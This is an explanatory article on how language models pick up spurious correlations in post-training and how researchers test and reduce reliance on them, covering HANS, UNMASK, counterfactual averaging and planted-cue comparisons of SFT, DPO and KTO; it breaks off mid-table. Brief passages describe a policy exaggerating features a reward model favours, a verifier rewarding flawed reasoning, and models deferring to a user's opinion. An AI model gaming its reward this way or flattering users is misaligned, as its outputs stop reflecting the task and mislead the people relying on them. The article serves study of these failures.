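# Spurious correlations learned in the post-training of language models, and how they are tested

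## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on one is measured

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, on smaller, more carefully chosen data, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-training data often contain spurious correlations, in which a feature of the text accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. A model can learn to rely on that feature instead of learning the task, and nobody may notice until the feature and the right answer no longer occur together.

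*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A filter keeps only the positive reviews that mention the restaurant's ambiance and the negative reviews that do not. The reviewer's verdict is a core feature because it determines the correct label. The mention of ambiance is a spurious feature because many people mention ambiance to criticize it. On the 4,038 training examples, a model that uses the verdict and a model that uses only the shortcut "ambiance means positive" make the same correct predictions. Telling the two models apart requires the kinds of reviews that the filter removed, and the test set has 4,279 of them.

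Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train a model on most of it and test on the rest. This misses reliance on a spurious correlation, because the test data carries the same correlation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but fails when the cow stands on a beach, because it had been relying on grass. They also trained a small network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have worked on held-out pictures from the same source. The network had used position, which became clear only when they moved the shapes.

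It is tempting to call this a failure of learning, but using the cue is often the best prediction the training data support. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work this out for a model that labels short biographies as "attorney" or "paralegal". In their training data 95% of the attorneys are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. If gender and job description are otherwise unrelated within each occupation, a model that fits these data perfectly follows the rule

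log-odds(paralegal, given the whole text) = log-odds(paralegal, given the job description) + log [P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)].

For a man the last term is log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. If the job description in a biography alone makes "paralegal" 90% likely, the probability drops to about 32% when the subject is a man, and the model answers "attorney". This reasoning is correct while the 95% figure holds, but it produces errors when the model is applied to a population where the proportion is different.

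### What the training methods learn from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses by raising the probability it assigns to each successive word of the example, given the prompt. The data contain only responses to imitate, with no indication of which properties made them good. If the good examples all have headings, the model learns to produce headings along with everything else. The cue can also be in the prompt. If prompts with a certain word nearly always come with one kind of response, the model may learn to associate the word with that kind of response.

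Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the model's probabilities before DPO. The model learns little from a property that both responses share, but it can learn from any property that regularly differs between them, whether or not that property is a good reason for the preference. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering set in which 90% of the preferred answers contain an irrelevant year, such as 1947, and none of the rejected answers do. A model trained on this set could learn that answers with years in them are better.

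Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. It makes the desirable responses more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. The two sets need not come from the same prompts, so they can differ by accident in more ways. For example, the responses in one set may be longer, more formal, or mostly about cooking.

A reward model also learns from preference pairs, but it outputs a score for a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces those that score well. The reward model can learn a spurious feature from human choices. For example, people may prefer longer answers partly because they look thorough. The language model can then exaggerate that feature well beyond anything in the original pairs, because it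 is trained to produce text that scores highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one. This removes spurious correlations that come from human preferences, but a model can still learn others. If the right option in a multiple-choice set is usually C, a model that guesses C will usually be rewarded. A check on the final answer also gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

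### Testing whether a model relies on a cue

A correlation in the data does not establish that a model uses it. In a standard dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this figure alone does not show whether a classifier trained on the dataset relies on the word. When they trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data, BERT relied on contradiction cues that did not affect RoBERTa. Measuring reliance therefore requires testing the model itself, and there are four common test designs.

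The reversed-correlation test uses items on which the cue points to the wrong answer. Matton and colleagues asked models to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and added a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In training, the opinion that the solution was incorrect accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The reversed test set swapped these proportions, and six models averaged about 6% accuracy on it. Half of the solutions were correct, so a model that had simply failed to learn grading would have scored around 50%, and a score as low as 6% requires following the opinion.

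Most results are less clear-cut. When accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a reversed test, part of the drop may come from the new items being harder or more unusual. Matton and colleagues avoided this problem for maths by keeping the same 2,600 solutions in every version of the test set and reassigning only the opinions. Reversed tests also work only for cues someone has thought of, and they don't measure how often those cues mislead in normal use.

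A counterfactual pair gets closer to cause and effect. The tester takes one input, changes the cue, keeps everything else as fixed as possible and compares the two outputs. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of swapping "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food" in a review, which should leave the predicted sentiment alone. The summary number is the flip rate. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) defines it, for a cue that recommends a wrong option X on a multiple-choice question, as

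flip rate = P(answer is X, with the cue) − P(answer is X, without the cue).

The subtraction matters because models pick some options more often than others anyway. On 2,116 questions, a cue that appealed to authority raised the rate of choosing the named wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small open models, but those models already chose that option about 22% of the time without any cue. Reporting the raw rate with the cue would have overstated the effect by those 22 points. (The experimenters picked this cue because it had the strongest effect in pilot runs, so the numbers are no guide to cues in general.)

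The method's weak point is that an edit may change more than the cue. Deleting a sentence of opinion removes only the cue, but changing a biography from a man's to a woman's means rewriting names, pronouns and titles. Matton and colleagues used one language model to make these edits and another to check them. Length is even harder to isolate, because making an answer longer always adds something to it. Ravuru and Srivastava combine this method with the reversed test. They first take real examples where the cue is present but the true label is not the one it suggests, and check whether the model still leans towards the cue's label. Since something else in those examples could be responsible, they then edit the cue out and measure how much the prediction changes.

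Accuracy by group can be measured without editing the test items, as long as they are labeled. The tester sorts the items by correct answer and by whether the spurious feature is present, then reports accuracy for each group. The lowest of these is called the worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on birds pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. The classifier's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

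Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a spurious cue. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test items have a helpful cue and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other 100 have a misleading cue and it gets 40% right. Its average accuracy is still 89.5%.

| Items | Number | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful cue | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| Misleading cue | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 89.5% | 895 |

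If the two rows are treated as the groups, average accuracy is 89.5%, worst-group accuracy is 40% and the gap between the groups is 55 points. A model that ignored the cue and scored 88% in both groups would have a lower average, so anyone choosing between the two by average accuracy would select the model that relies on the cue. The 40% is based on only 100 items, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. A group can also score badly because its items are hard regardless of the cue, which is a reason to follow up with counterfactual pairs.

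The partial-input test removes a part of the input that the task should require and checks whether the model can still answer. In natural language inference, the tester removes the first sentence (the premise) and leaves the second (the hypothesis). In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a classifier on hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy, compared with 88.3% with both sentences. Random guessing among the three possible labels would be right about a third of the time, so the hypotheses clearly contained cues to the correct labels.

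The test shows less than it seems to, whether the model succeeds or fails. Failure on partial input does not show that a dataset is free of spurious correlations. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with a code word hidden in each sentence of a pair, so that the label was trivial to predict from both sentences together but impossible to predict from either one alone. In the real dataset, adding just the last noun of the premise was enough to solve 15% of the examples that could not be solved from the hypothesis alone.

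Even when a model can succeed on partial input, a model given the full input may still use the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a simpler or partial-input model had got right and rewrote the context that partial-input models don't see, so that the correct label changed. A model with the full input gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. For the eighth, which turned a neutral pair into one where the second sentence follows from the first, it did so 42% of the time.

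Recent models make partial-input tests even harder to interpret because they can sometimes infer the missing part of the input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was shallow. One model picked "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen, and it no longer answered correctly when the researchers replaced that option with a gas stove. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the missing question and answered that. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model does, but a high partial-input score alone no longer shows that a model relied on a shortcut.

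### Two comparisons behind "post-training made it worse"

All four tests describe a model as it stands. Determining whether post-training caused what they find requires comparisons with other models. Comparing the model before and after post-training gives the net change, and comparing it with a copy trained without the cue isolates the cue's effect. In an invented example, the gap between results on items with a helpful cue and items with a misleading one is 10 points before post-training and 25 points after training on data that contain the cue, a net increase of 15 points. A copy of the starting model, trained in the same way on data without the cue, ends up with a gap of 6 points. Training without the cue therefore reduced the gap by 4 points, and including the cue added 19.

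Matton and colleagues report enough results to do this with real models. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and values near 0 mean the ranking is backwards. In the table, "matched" means that the cue points the same way as in training, and the gap is the matched AUROC minus the reversed AUROC. Each fine-tuned model here learned from the answer alone, in a single training run.

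| Task and model | Matched | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths grading, before fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.113 | 0.835 |
| Maths grading, balanced data | 0.786 | 0.791 | −0.005 |
| Maths grading, data with the cue | 0.964 | 0.077 | 0.887 |
| Occupation, before fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.052 |
| Occupation, balanced data | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.011 |
| Occupation, data with the cue | 0.992 | 0.378 | 0.614 |

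For occupation, either comparison gives roughly the same answer, because the models barely used gender at the start and learned to use it from the cue in the training data. For maths grading, the contaminated data did more damage than the before-and-after comparison suggests. The gap rose only from 0.835 to 0.887, but balanced training nearly eliminated it, so the contaminated data both prevented that improvement and slightly widened the gap. The developers of the starting models had already instruction-tuned them, so "before" here does not mean before all post-training, and the experiment cannot show where the models' deference to the user's opinion came from.

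The choice of clean data also matters. In this experiment, the balanced data still contained opinions, but they carried no information about the right answer, so training actively taught the models to disregard them. A control using solutions with no opinions attached would give a model no particular reason to stop listening to the user. It might leave much of the original gap in place, in which case the share of the gap attributed to the cue would be much smaller.

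## Fine-tuned classifiers and the test sets that expose their shortcuts

Much of the early work on shortcuts in language models used natural language inference, a task in which a model labels a hypothesis as entailment if it follows from a premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if it does neither. The two standard datasets are SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). To build them, researchers showed crowd workers a premise, such as a photo caption, and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

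This procedure left clues to the labels in the sentences. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral sentence. Many workers wrote similar sentences. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, extra purposes and details became signs of a neutral pair, and "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 words while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Such patterns, which come from how people produced the data, are called annotation artefacts.

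In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how well artefacts predict the label. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. They then divided the test items into an easy set, which this classifier got right, and a hard set, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The hard items may also be difficult for other reasons, which could explain some of the difference, but the overall score of 86.5% still overstated how well the model handled inference without helpful artefacts.

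Cleaning the data afterwards is difficult. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels, entailment and neutral. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artefacts in three datasets that language models had written. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses in one of these datasets did much better on the other two than on SNLI, which people wrote. This suggests that the models produce similar artefacts, which differ from those in human writing.

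### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect a shortcut that involves comparing the premise with the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers were predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. They built a test set called HANS around three versions of this shortcut.

| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | Example where it fails |
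|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

The MNLI training set gave good reason to expect these rules in models trained on it. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could keep the overlap rule and learn an exception for negation.

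To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in total, using nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order. A model therefore can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

BERT and three older kinds of model were trained on MNLI and then tested on HANS. BERT scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four models were right on nearly every pair where the answer was entailment, but they mostly scored below 10% on the other pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

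Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy, which averaged 76%, was about the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%).

The training data seems to have been the main problem. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score rose slightly to 84.4%. McCoy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the added examples, to check whether the models had only memorised the templates. BERT handled some of the missing types well but scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added data still contained many passives that do not. The extra examples may have taught it a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

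### How more recent models do

Progress on HANS has been uneven. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI still scores only about 52% on HANS overall, while RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, scores 74.5%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports fine-tuned classifiers that predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Half of the pairs are non-entailment, so these classifiers got at most about 11% of that half right.

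Larger language models can show the same bias in a weaker form. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a prompt-based version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.9% on the entailment pairs and 42.3% on the non-entailment pairs, for an overall score of 70.6%. This is far better than BERT's score in 2019, but the model still answered "entailment" for more than half of the non-entailment pairs. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

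*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) ran a version of the partial-input test on larger models, removing all the nouns from the sentences. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on the intact MNLI items and kept 56% of its advantage over chance without the nouns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. On ANLI, another inference dataset, all three kept about a quarter of their advantage. The MNLI results are consistent with models using artefacts such as negation, but some inferences can be validly made from the remaining words.

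When a model loses accuracy on damaged input, part of the drop may come from defaulting to one label rather than from a loss of understanding. With nouns removed, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer on 65% of MNLI items, up from 38%. Correcting for this preference reduced the measured fall in accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points.

### Discovering shortcuts automatically

HANS covers three heuristics because McCoy and colleagues thought of them. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK is an attempt to automate the search, so that nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. It works in five steps:

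1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a negation. A second language model checks the code, and the pipeline merges patterns that are nearly the same.
2. The pipeline runs the code on 5,000 examples and tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The association has to appear again in examples that the first test did not use.
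3. It then runs the reversed test from the previous section on the trained classifier, and drops any pattern that the classifier shows no sign of following.
4. GPT-4o edits each remaining pattern out of real examples. The code confirms that it is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relationship between the sentences is the same. If the edits lower the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut.
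5. Finally, the code sorts the training data into groups by pattern and label, which researchers can use to retrain the classifier on more balanced data.

On MNLI, ten patterns passed the second step. They included patterns that earlier researchers had found by hand: three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio for contradiction was 10.01, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone, but the test did not show that either model relied on it.

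To check whether the pipeline would accept any pattern it was given, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried it on film reviews, where they expected no shortcuts. Sentiment words are associated with the label in these reviews because they help make a review positive or negative. Thirteen patterns passed the statistical step and were common enough to edit, but none passed the editing step. This is reassuring, although it comes from one training run of one model. In a separate check of 100 accepted edits on the main data, 94 had kept the correct label.

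UNMASK has two main limitations. An edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes. UNMASK also tends to miss shortcuts based on topic or writing style, because they are hard to express as a line of code.

Retraining with the discovered groups reduced the problem but did not solve it. The method that scored best on HANS trained the classifier together with a small model that was given only the patterns, so learning them did less to lower the classifier's training loss. BERT's HANS score rose from about 52% to 65%, with a spread of over 4 points between runs, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to about 78.6%.

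CivilComments tests for a different shortcut, in which a classifier treats the mention of an identity group as a sign of toxicity. Classifiers can learn this because the dataset's online comments are labeled toxic or not toxic, and mentions of certain groups often occur in toxic comments in the training data. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average but only 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups, each pairing a label with one of eight identities. When Ravuru and Srastava retrained only its final layer on balanced groups from UNMASK, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8% and average accuracy fell to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with the same method and human-labeled groups. UNMASK's groups led to the higher figure even though its patterns covered only six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female".

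RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS before any correction, but worse on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%. Better pretraining evidently helps with some shortcuts but not others. One possible reason is that a model that handles grammar better can use it instead of counting shared words, but grammar doesn't help it decide whether an identity term makes a comment toxic.

### When text cues displace the video

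The partial-input test can also track what fine-tuning adds to a model. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, applied it to models that answer questions about video clips. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 57,000 multiple-choice questions about what action a clip shows, drawn from the Something-Something v2 dataset. The options include similar actions, such as moving an object left and moving it right. Before training, they removed every question that the model answered correctly in all three attempts without seeing the clip.

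Shin and colleagues then tested the model both with the video and with only the question and options. Perception Test is a separate benchmark with different videos, questions and answer styles. The researchers filtered it in the same way but did not train on it.

| Test set and model | With video | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2, before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 points |
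| Something-Something v2, after fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test, before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test, after fine-tuning | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 points |

On Something-Something v2, the model learned to answer more questions from text, but it also gained more from the video than before. Someone who saw only the rise from 49.1% to 89.6% would think fine-tuning had gone very well.

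On Perception Test, by contrast, accuracy from text alone rose by 17.0 points while accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, so the gain from adding the video fell from 39.8 to 22.8 points. If the model had learned useful text cues and still used the video as well as before, its accuracy with both should have risen. Shin and colleagues conclude that the text cues displaced some of the model's use of the video.

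The subtraction alone is inconclusive. All 17 points could come from questions the model already answered correctly with the video, in which case it might have learned a second way to reach the same answers without losing the first. The filtering also lowers the starting score by removing questions the original model could answer from text, so a model that merely guessed differently would do somewhat better on the remaining questions.

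Two further results make displacement more likely. Shin and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty across the answer options, where 100% means it gave them all equal probability. On Perception Test, the fine-tuned model's uncertainty was 33% without the video, and adding the video lowered this only to 14%. The model's predictions already mostly favored one answer without any visual evidence.

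They also trained a copy of the model on the same data while restricting what it could learn from text. They first recorded the original model's internal activations on text-only inputs and found the main directions in which these varied. After each training step, they removed the part of the weight change that acted on those directions. The copy reached 89.2% on Something-Something v2, close to ordinary fine-tuning, but its text-only accuracy rose by 6.0 points instead of 30.5. On Perception Test it scored 64.3% with the video, against 61.1% for the ordinary version. Blocking an equally large random set of directions made almost no difference on Something-Something v2, so limiting the amount of change was not enough to suppress the shortcut.

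Text-only accuracy rose by at least 20 points in all seven models tested, and it was already well above chance after training on only 1,000 questions. Shuffling the answer options in every pass through the data barely affected this accuracy, which suggests that the cue was in the wording of the options.

### Three remedies and what they require

Shin and colleagues needed to know that the model should not answer from text alone, but not which wording gave answers away. Other remedies require different knowledge. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) remove part of what fine-tuning changed. Matton and colleagues edit the cue in each input at test time and average the model's answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe the spurious correlation in the training prompts.

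| Remedy | When it is applied | Knowledge of the shortcut needed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating the update | After training | None for the cut itself, but labeled groups to choose its size | Access to both sets of weights, and up to 2 points of accuracy |
| Averaging over edits | Each time the model is used | The cue and all its possible values | One edit and one model query for each value |
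| Naming the correlation | During training | The cue and the answer it suggests | A new training run, and possibly more use of the cue on request |

Sun and Troitskii start from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, a standard technique called singular value decomposition writes this difference as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

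with the terms in order of size. Each term responds to one direction in the layer's input (v) and adds to one direction in its output (u), with strength σ. They keep the largest terms, delete the rest and add the shortened update back to the original weights. Their hypothesis is that broad patterns useful for the task end up in the large terms, while less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, end up in the small ones.

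They tested three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER (fact-checking) and QQP (paired questions). In the last three, word overlap is the likely shortcut. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the accuracy gap between items where the shortcut helps and items where it misleads. Keeping 5% to 20% of the terms reduced the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. In the abstract, they claim a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but the 68% they report for that dataset is a reduction of about three times.

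Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't tell how much of each improvement comes from selectively removing the shortcut and how much from partly undoing the fine-tuning. Deleting most of an update also moves the model back towards its original state, which may have relied less on the shortcut. But keeping random terms or only the smallest ones worked worse on CivilComments, so which terms are kept does matter.

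They also built a case where only the second explanation was possible. They added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. Fine-tuning on this set reduced accuracy on balanced test data to about 51%. Truncation raised accuracy towards 87%, but only by returning the model to its original state.

The method also requires some idea of what the shortcut is, because the best cutoff varied between models and datasets, and finding it requires test items labeled by group. Sun and Troitskii report the cutoff that reduced the gap most within the 2-point limit, which probably makes the reported reductions somewhat optimistic.

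In the attorney and paralegal example from the previous section, the model lowered the probability of "paralegal" from 90% to 32% for a man, and would raise it to 99% for a woman. Matton and colleagues' method creates both versions of the biography and averages the two probabilities. The result is about 66% whichever version it starts with, so the model answers "paralegal" in both cases.

The average is still lower than the correct 90%. Simple averaging puts the examples in the right order, but it distorts the probabilities. A refined version gives more weight to the edit that the model considers more likely as a piece of text. In this example, 86% of people with such a job description would be women in the training data, and weighting the two answers accordingly gives

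0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.321 ≈ 0.90.

This works only if the model's estimate of each text's likelihood reflects the same data as its answers. Matton and colleagues found that the weighted version did well when the model had been fine-tuned on the whole text, but simple averaging was better when it had been fine-tuned only on the label. They therefore added checks to choose between the two without labeled data.

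On the reversed test for occupation, simple averaging raised the mean AUROC of six label-only models from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as training on balanced data. For maths grading it rose from 0.077 to 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training. Averaging can cancel out the user's opinion, but it can't give the model grading skills it failed to learn because the opinion was an easier cue. Editing is also much easier for maths grading, where a fixed rule was enough to change the opinions, than for biographies, where changing gender throughout the text required Claude Opus.

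Wichers and colleagues intervene earlier, by describing the spurious correlation in the training prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using the ambiance cue from the previous section. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0 to 2. Each prompt also listed the topics in the review, which made the cue easier to learn. For the treated model, the training prompts included a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." At test time they left the sentence out and reversed the correlation.

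Training with the best of these sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. This may be because the sentence already leads the model to give high ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, so the training examples do less to change how it behaves without the sentence. Consistent with this, sentences that made the original model rely more on ambiance also protected better against learning to rely on it, with a correlation of 0.90. Telling the model only at test time that any review could have any rating made little difference.

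The description has to be accurate. Sentences that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, and specific descriptions worked better than vague ones. Wording also mattered in a separate experiment on sycophancy, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". When the test prompt told it to rely on ambiance, the treated restaurant model did so more than the untreated one, so the method seems to make the shortcut conditional on an instruction instead of removing it.

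When the training data did not contain the spurious correlation, adding the instruction did not significantly reduce task performance. A developer could therefore try it on a suspected shortcut without first confirming that the data contain one. UNMASK might help identify possible shortcuts, since it produces written descriptions of patterns and the labels they suggest.

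## Planted cues compared under SFT, DPO and KTO

Most of the models described so far learned their shortcuts through SFT, on labels or example answers. Preference training uses different data and a different objective, so it could make the same cue easier or harder to learn. Shuieh and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, compared the methods in a workshop paper from May 2025. They planted cues in nine training sets and used each set to train three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, by SFT, DPO and KTO. They made two versions of each set, one with 10% contaminated examples and one with 90%, and so trained 162 models in total.

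The models had to answer questions about a passage, solve school maths problems, or write text that met constraints such as a maximum sentence length. GPT-4o mini judged most of the answers about passages, and fixed rules checked the maths and the constraints.

### Feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness

Shuieh and colleagues planted two types of cue. In the first, which they call feature ambiguity, the good responses contain something unnecessary that the bad responses lack, such as the irrelevant date described in the first section. In the second, distributional narrowness, the training examples cover only a small part of the task. For example, every correct answer in one maths set is between 1 and 5, so a model could learn to guess small numbers.

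The published examples are less clear-cut than these definitions. The date-cue example gives a passage about the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez and asks when he made his world championship debut. The preferred response gives the date, and the rejected one says he is the youngest Spanish rider to reach a podium. The date answers the question, so it is a core feature. If many pairs are like this one, a model that learned to prefer dates would be partly right.

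The example for the 1–5 range asks how many baseball cards a girl keeps. The answer is 20, but the prompt then says to divide it by 20, which gives 1. The rejected response also reaches 20 but stops before the division. A model could learn from this pair to finish the calculation without learning anything about the size of answers.

In one of the sentence-ending examples, the user asks for sentences of at most 12 words that all end in "upon". The preferred response begins "The sun rises high in the sky upon." The rejected response keeps to the word limit but ends only one of its two sentences with "upon". The idea is that a model may learn to treat the ending as the mark of a good response and neglect the other constraints, although in this prompt the user did ask for the ending.

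Only the preference methods can teach a model that dates separate good answers from bad ones, because SFT leaves out the rejected responses. Suppose a rule picks whichever response has a date and guesses when neither does. If 10% of the preferred responses have a date and no rejected ones do, the rule picks correctly in

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 55%

of pairs. With dates in 90% of the preferred responses, it picks correctly in 95%. The 10% version is therefore a weakly contaminated set and not a clean one.

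### Accuracy at the two contamination levels

The table gives the mean accuracy of the three models, first at 10% contamination and then at 90%.

| Training set | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: certain words in good answers | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.311 → 0.306 | 0.305 → 0.307 |
| Documents: a date in good answers | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.304 → 0.317 | 0.311 → 0.302 |
| Documents: answer in the last 70% of the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.302 → 0.290 | 0.305 → 0.301 |
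| Documents: "no answer" as every chosen response | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.307 → 0.200 | 0.309 → 0.284 |
| Maths: certain words in good answers | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.775 → 0.781 |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.800 → 0.751 | 0.787 → 0.779 |

At 10% contamination, SFT leads on all four document sets by about 9 to 16 points and trails on both maths sets by 22 to 26. These gaps don't show which method is more vulnerable to the cue, because a method can also score low if it suits the task badly or was trained with poor settings. The change in score from 10% to 90% contamination is better evidence of vulnerability, and it shows a different pattern.

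On documents, SFT had the higher scores but also the largest drops. It fell by 35.7 points on the "no answer" set, compared with 10.7 for KTO and 2.5 for DPO. When the answers came late in the passage, SFT fell by 11.9 points, while KTO and DPO hardly changed. The word and date cues made little difference to any method. In maths, SFT's scores were low but did not fall as the cue became more common. They rose slightly with the word cue and by 10.5 points with the restricted range.

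SFT collapses on the "no answer" set because nine in ten training examples have the same response whatever the question, and SFT trains the model to reproduce it. DPO can widen the gap between the two responses in a pair partly by making the rejected one less likely.

DPO never lost more than 2.5 points on a document set, and KTO's one substantial loss was on a set where SFT lost over three times as much. These results don't support Shuieh and colleagues' conclusion that preference methods can be more vulnerable to surface cues in document questions when those cues dominate the training set. SFT's maths scores were low, but having more cues didn't lower them further, as it should have if the cues were responsible. The scores therefore don't support the paper's description of SFT as more susceptible to shortcuts in maths.

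Some of their other conclusions fit the results better. They note that SFT drops more sharply on documents, which is true of two of the four sets. They also say DPO and KTO stay robust in maths. This fits DPO well, but KTO lost 4.9 points with the restricted range, with drops in all three models.

They suggest more tentatively that larger models may resist the cues better. The "no answer" results don't show a consistent pattern:

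| Model | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
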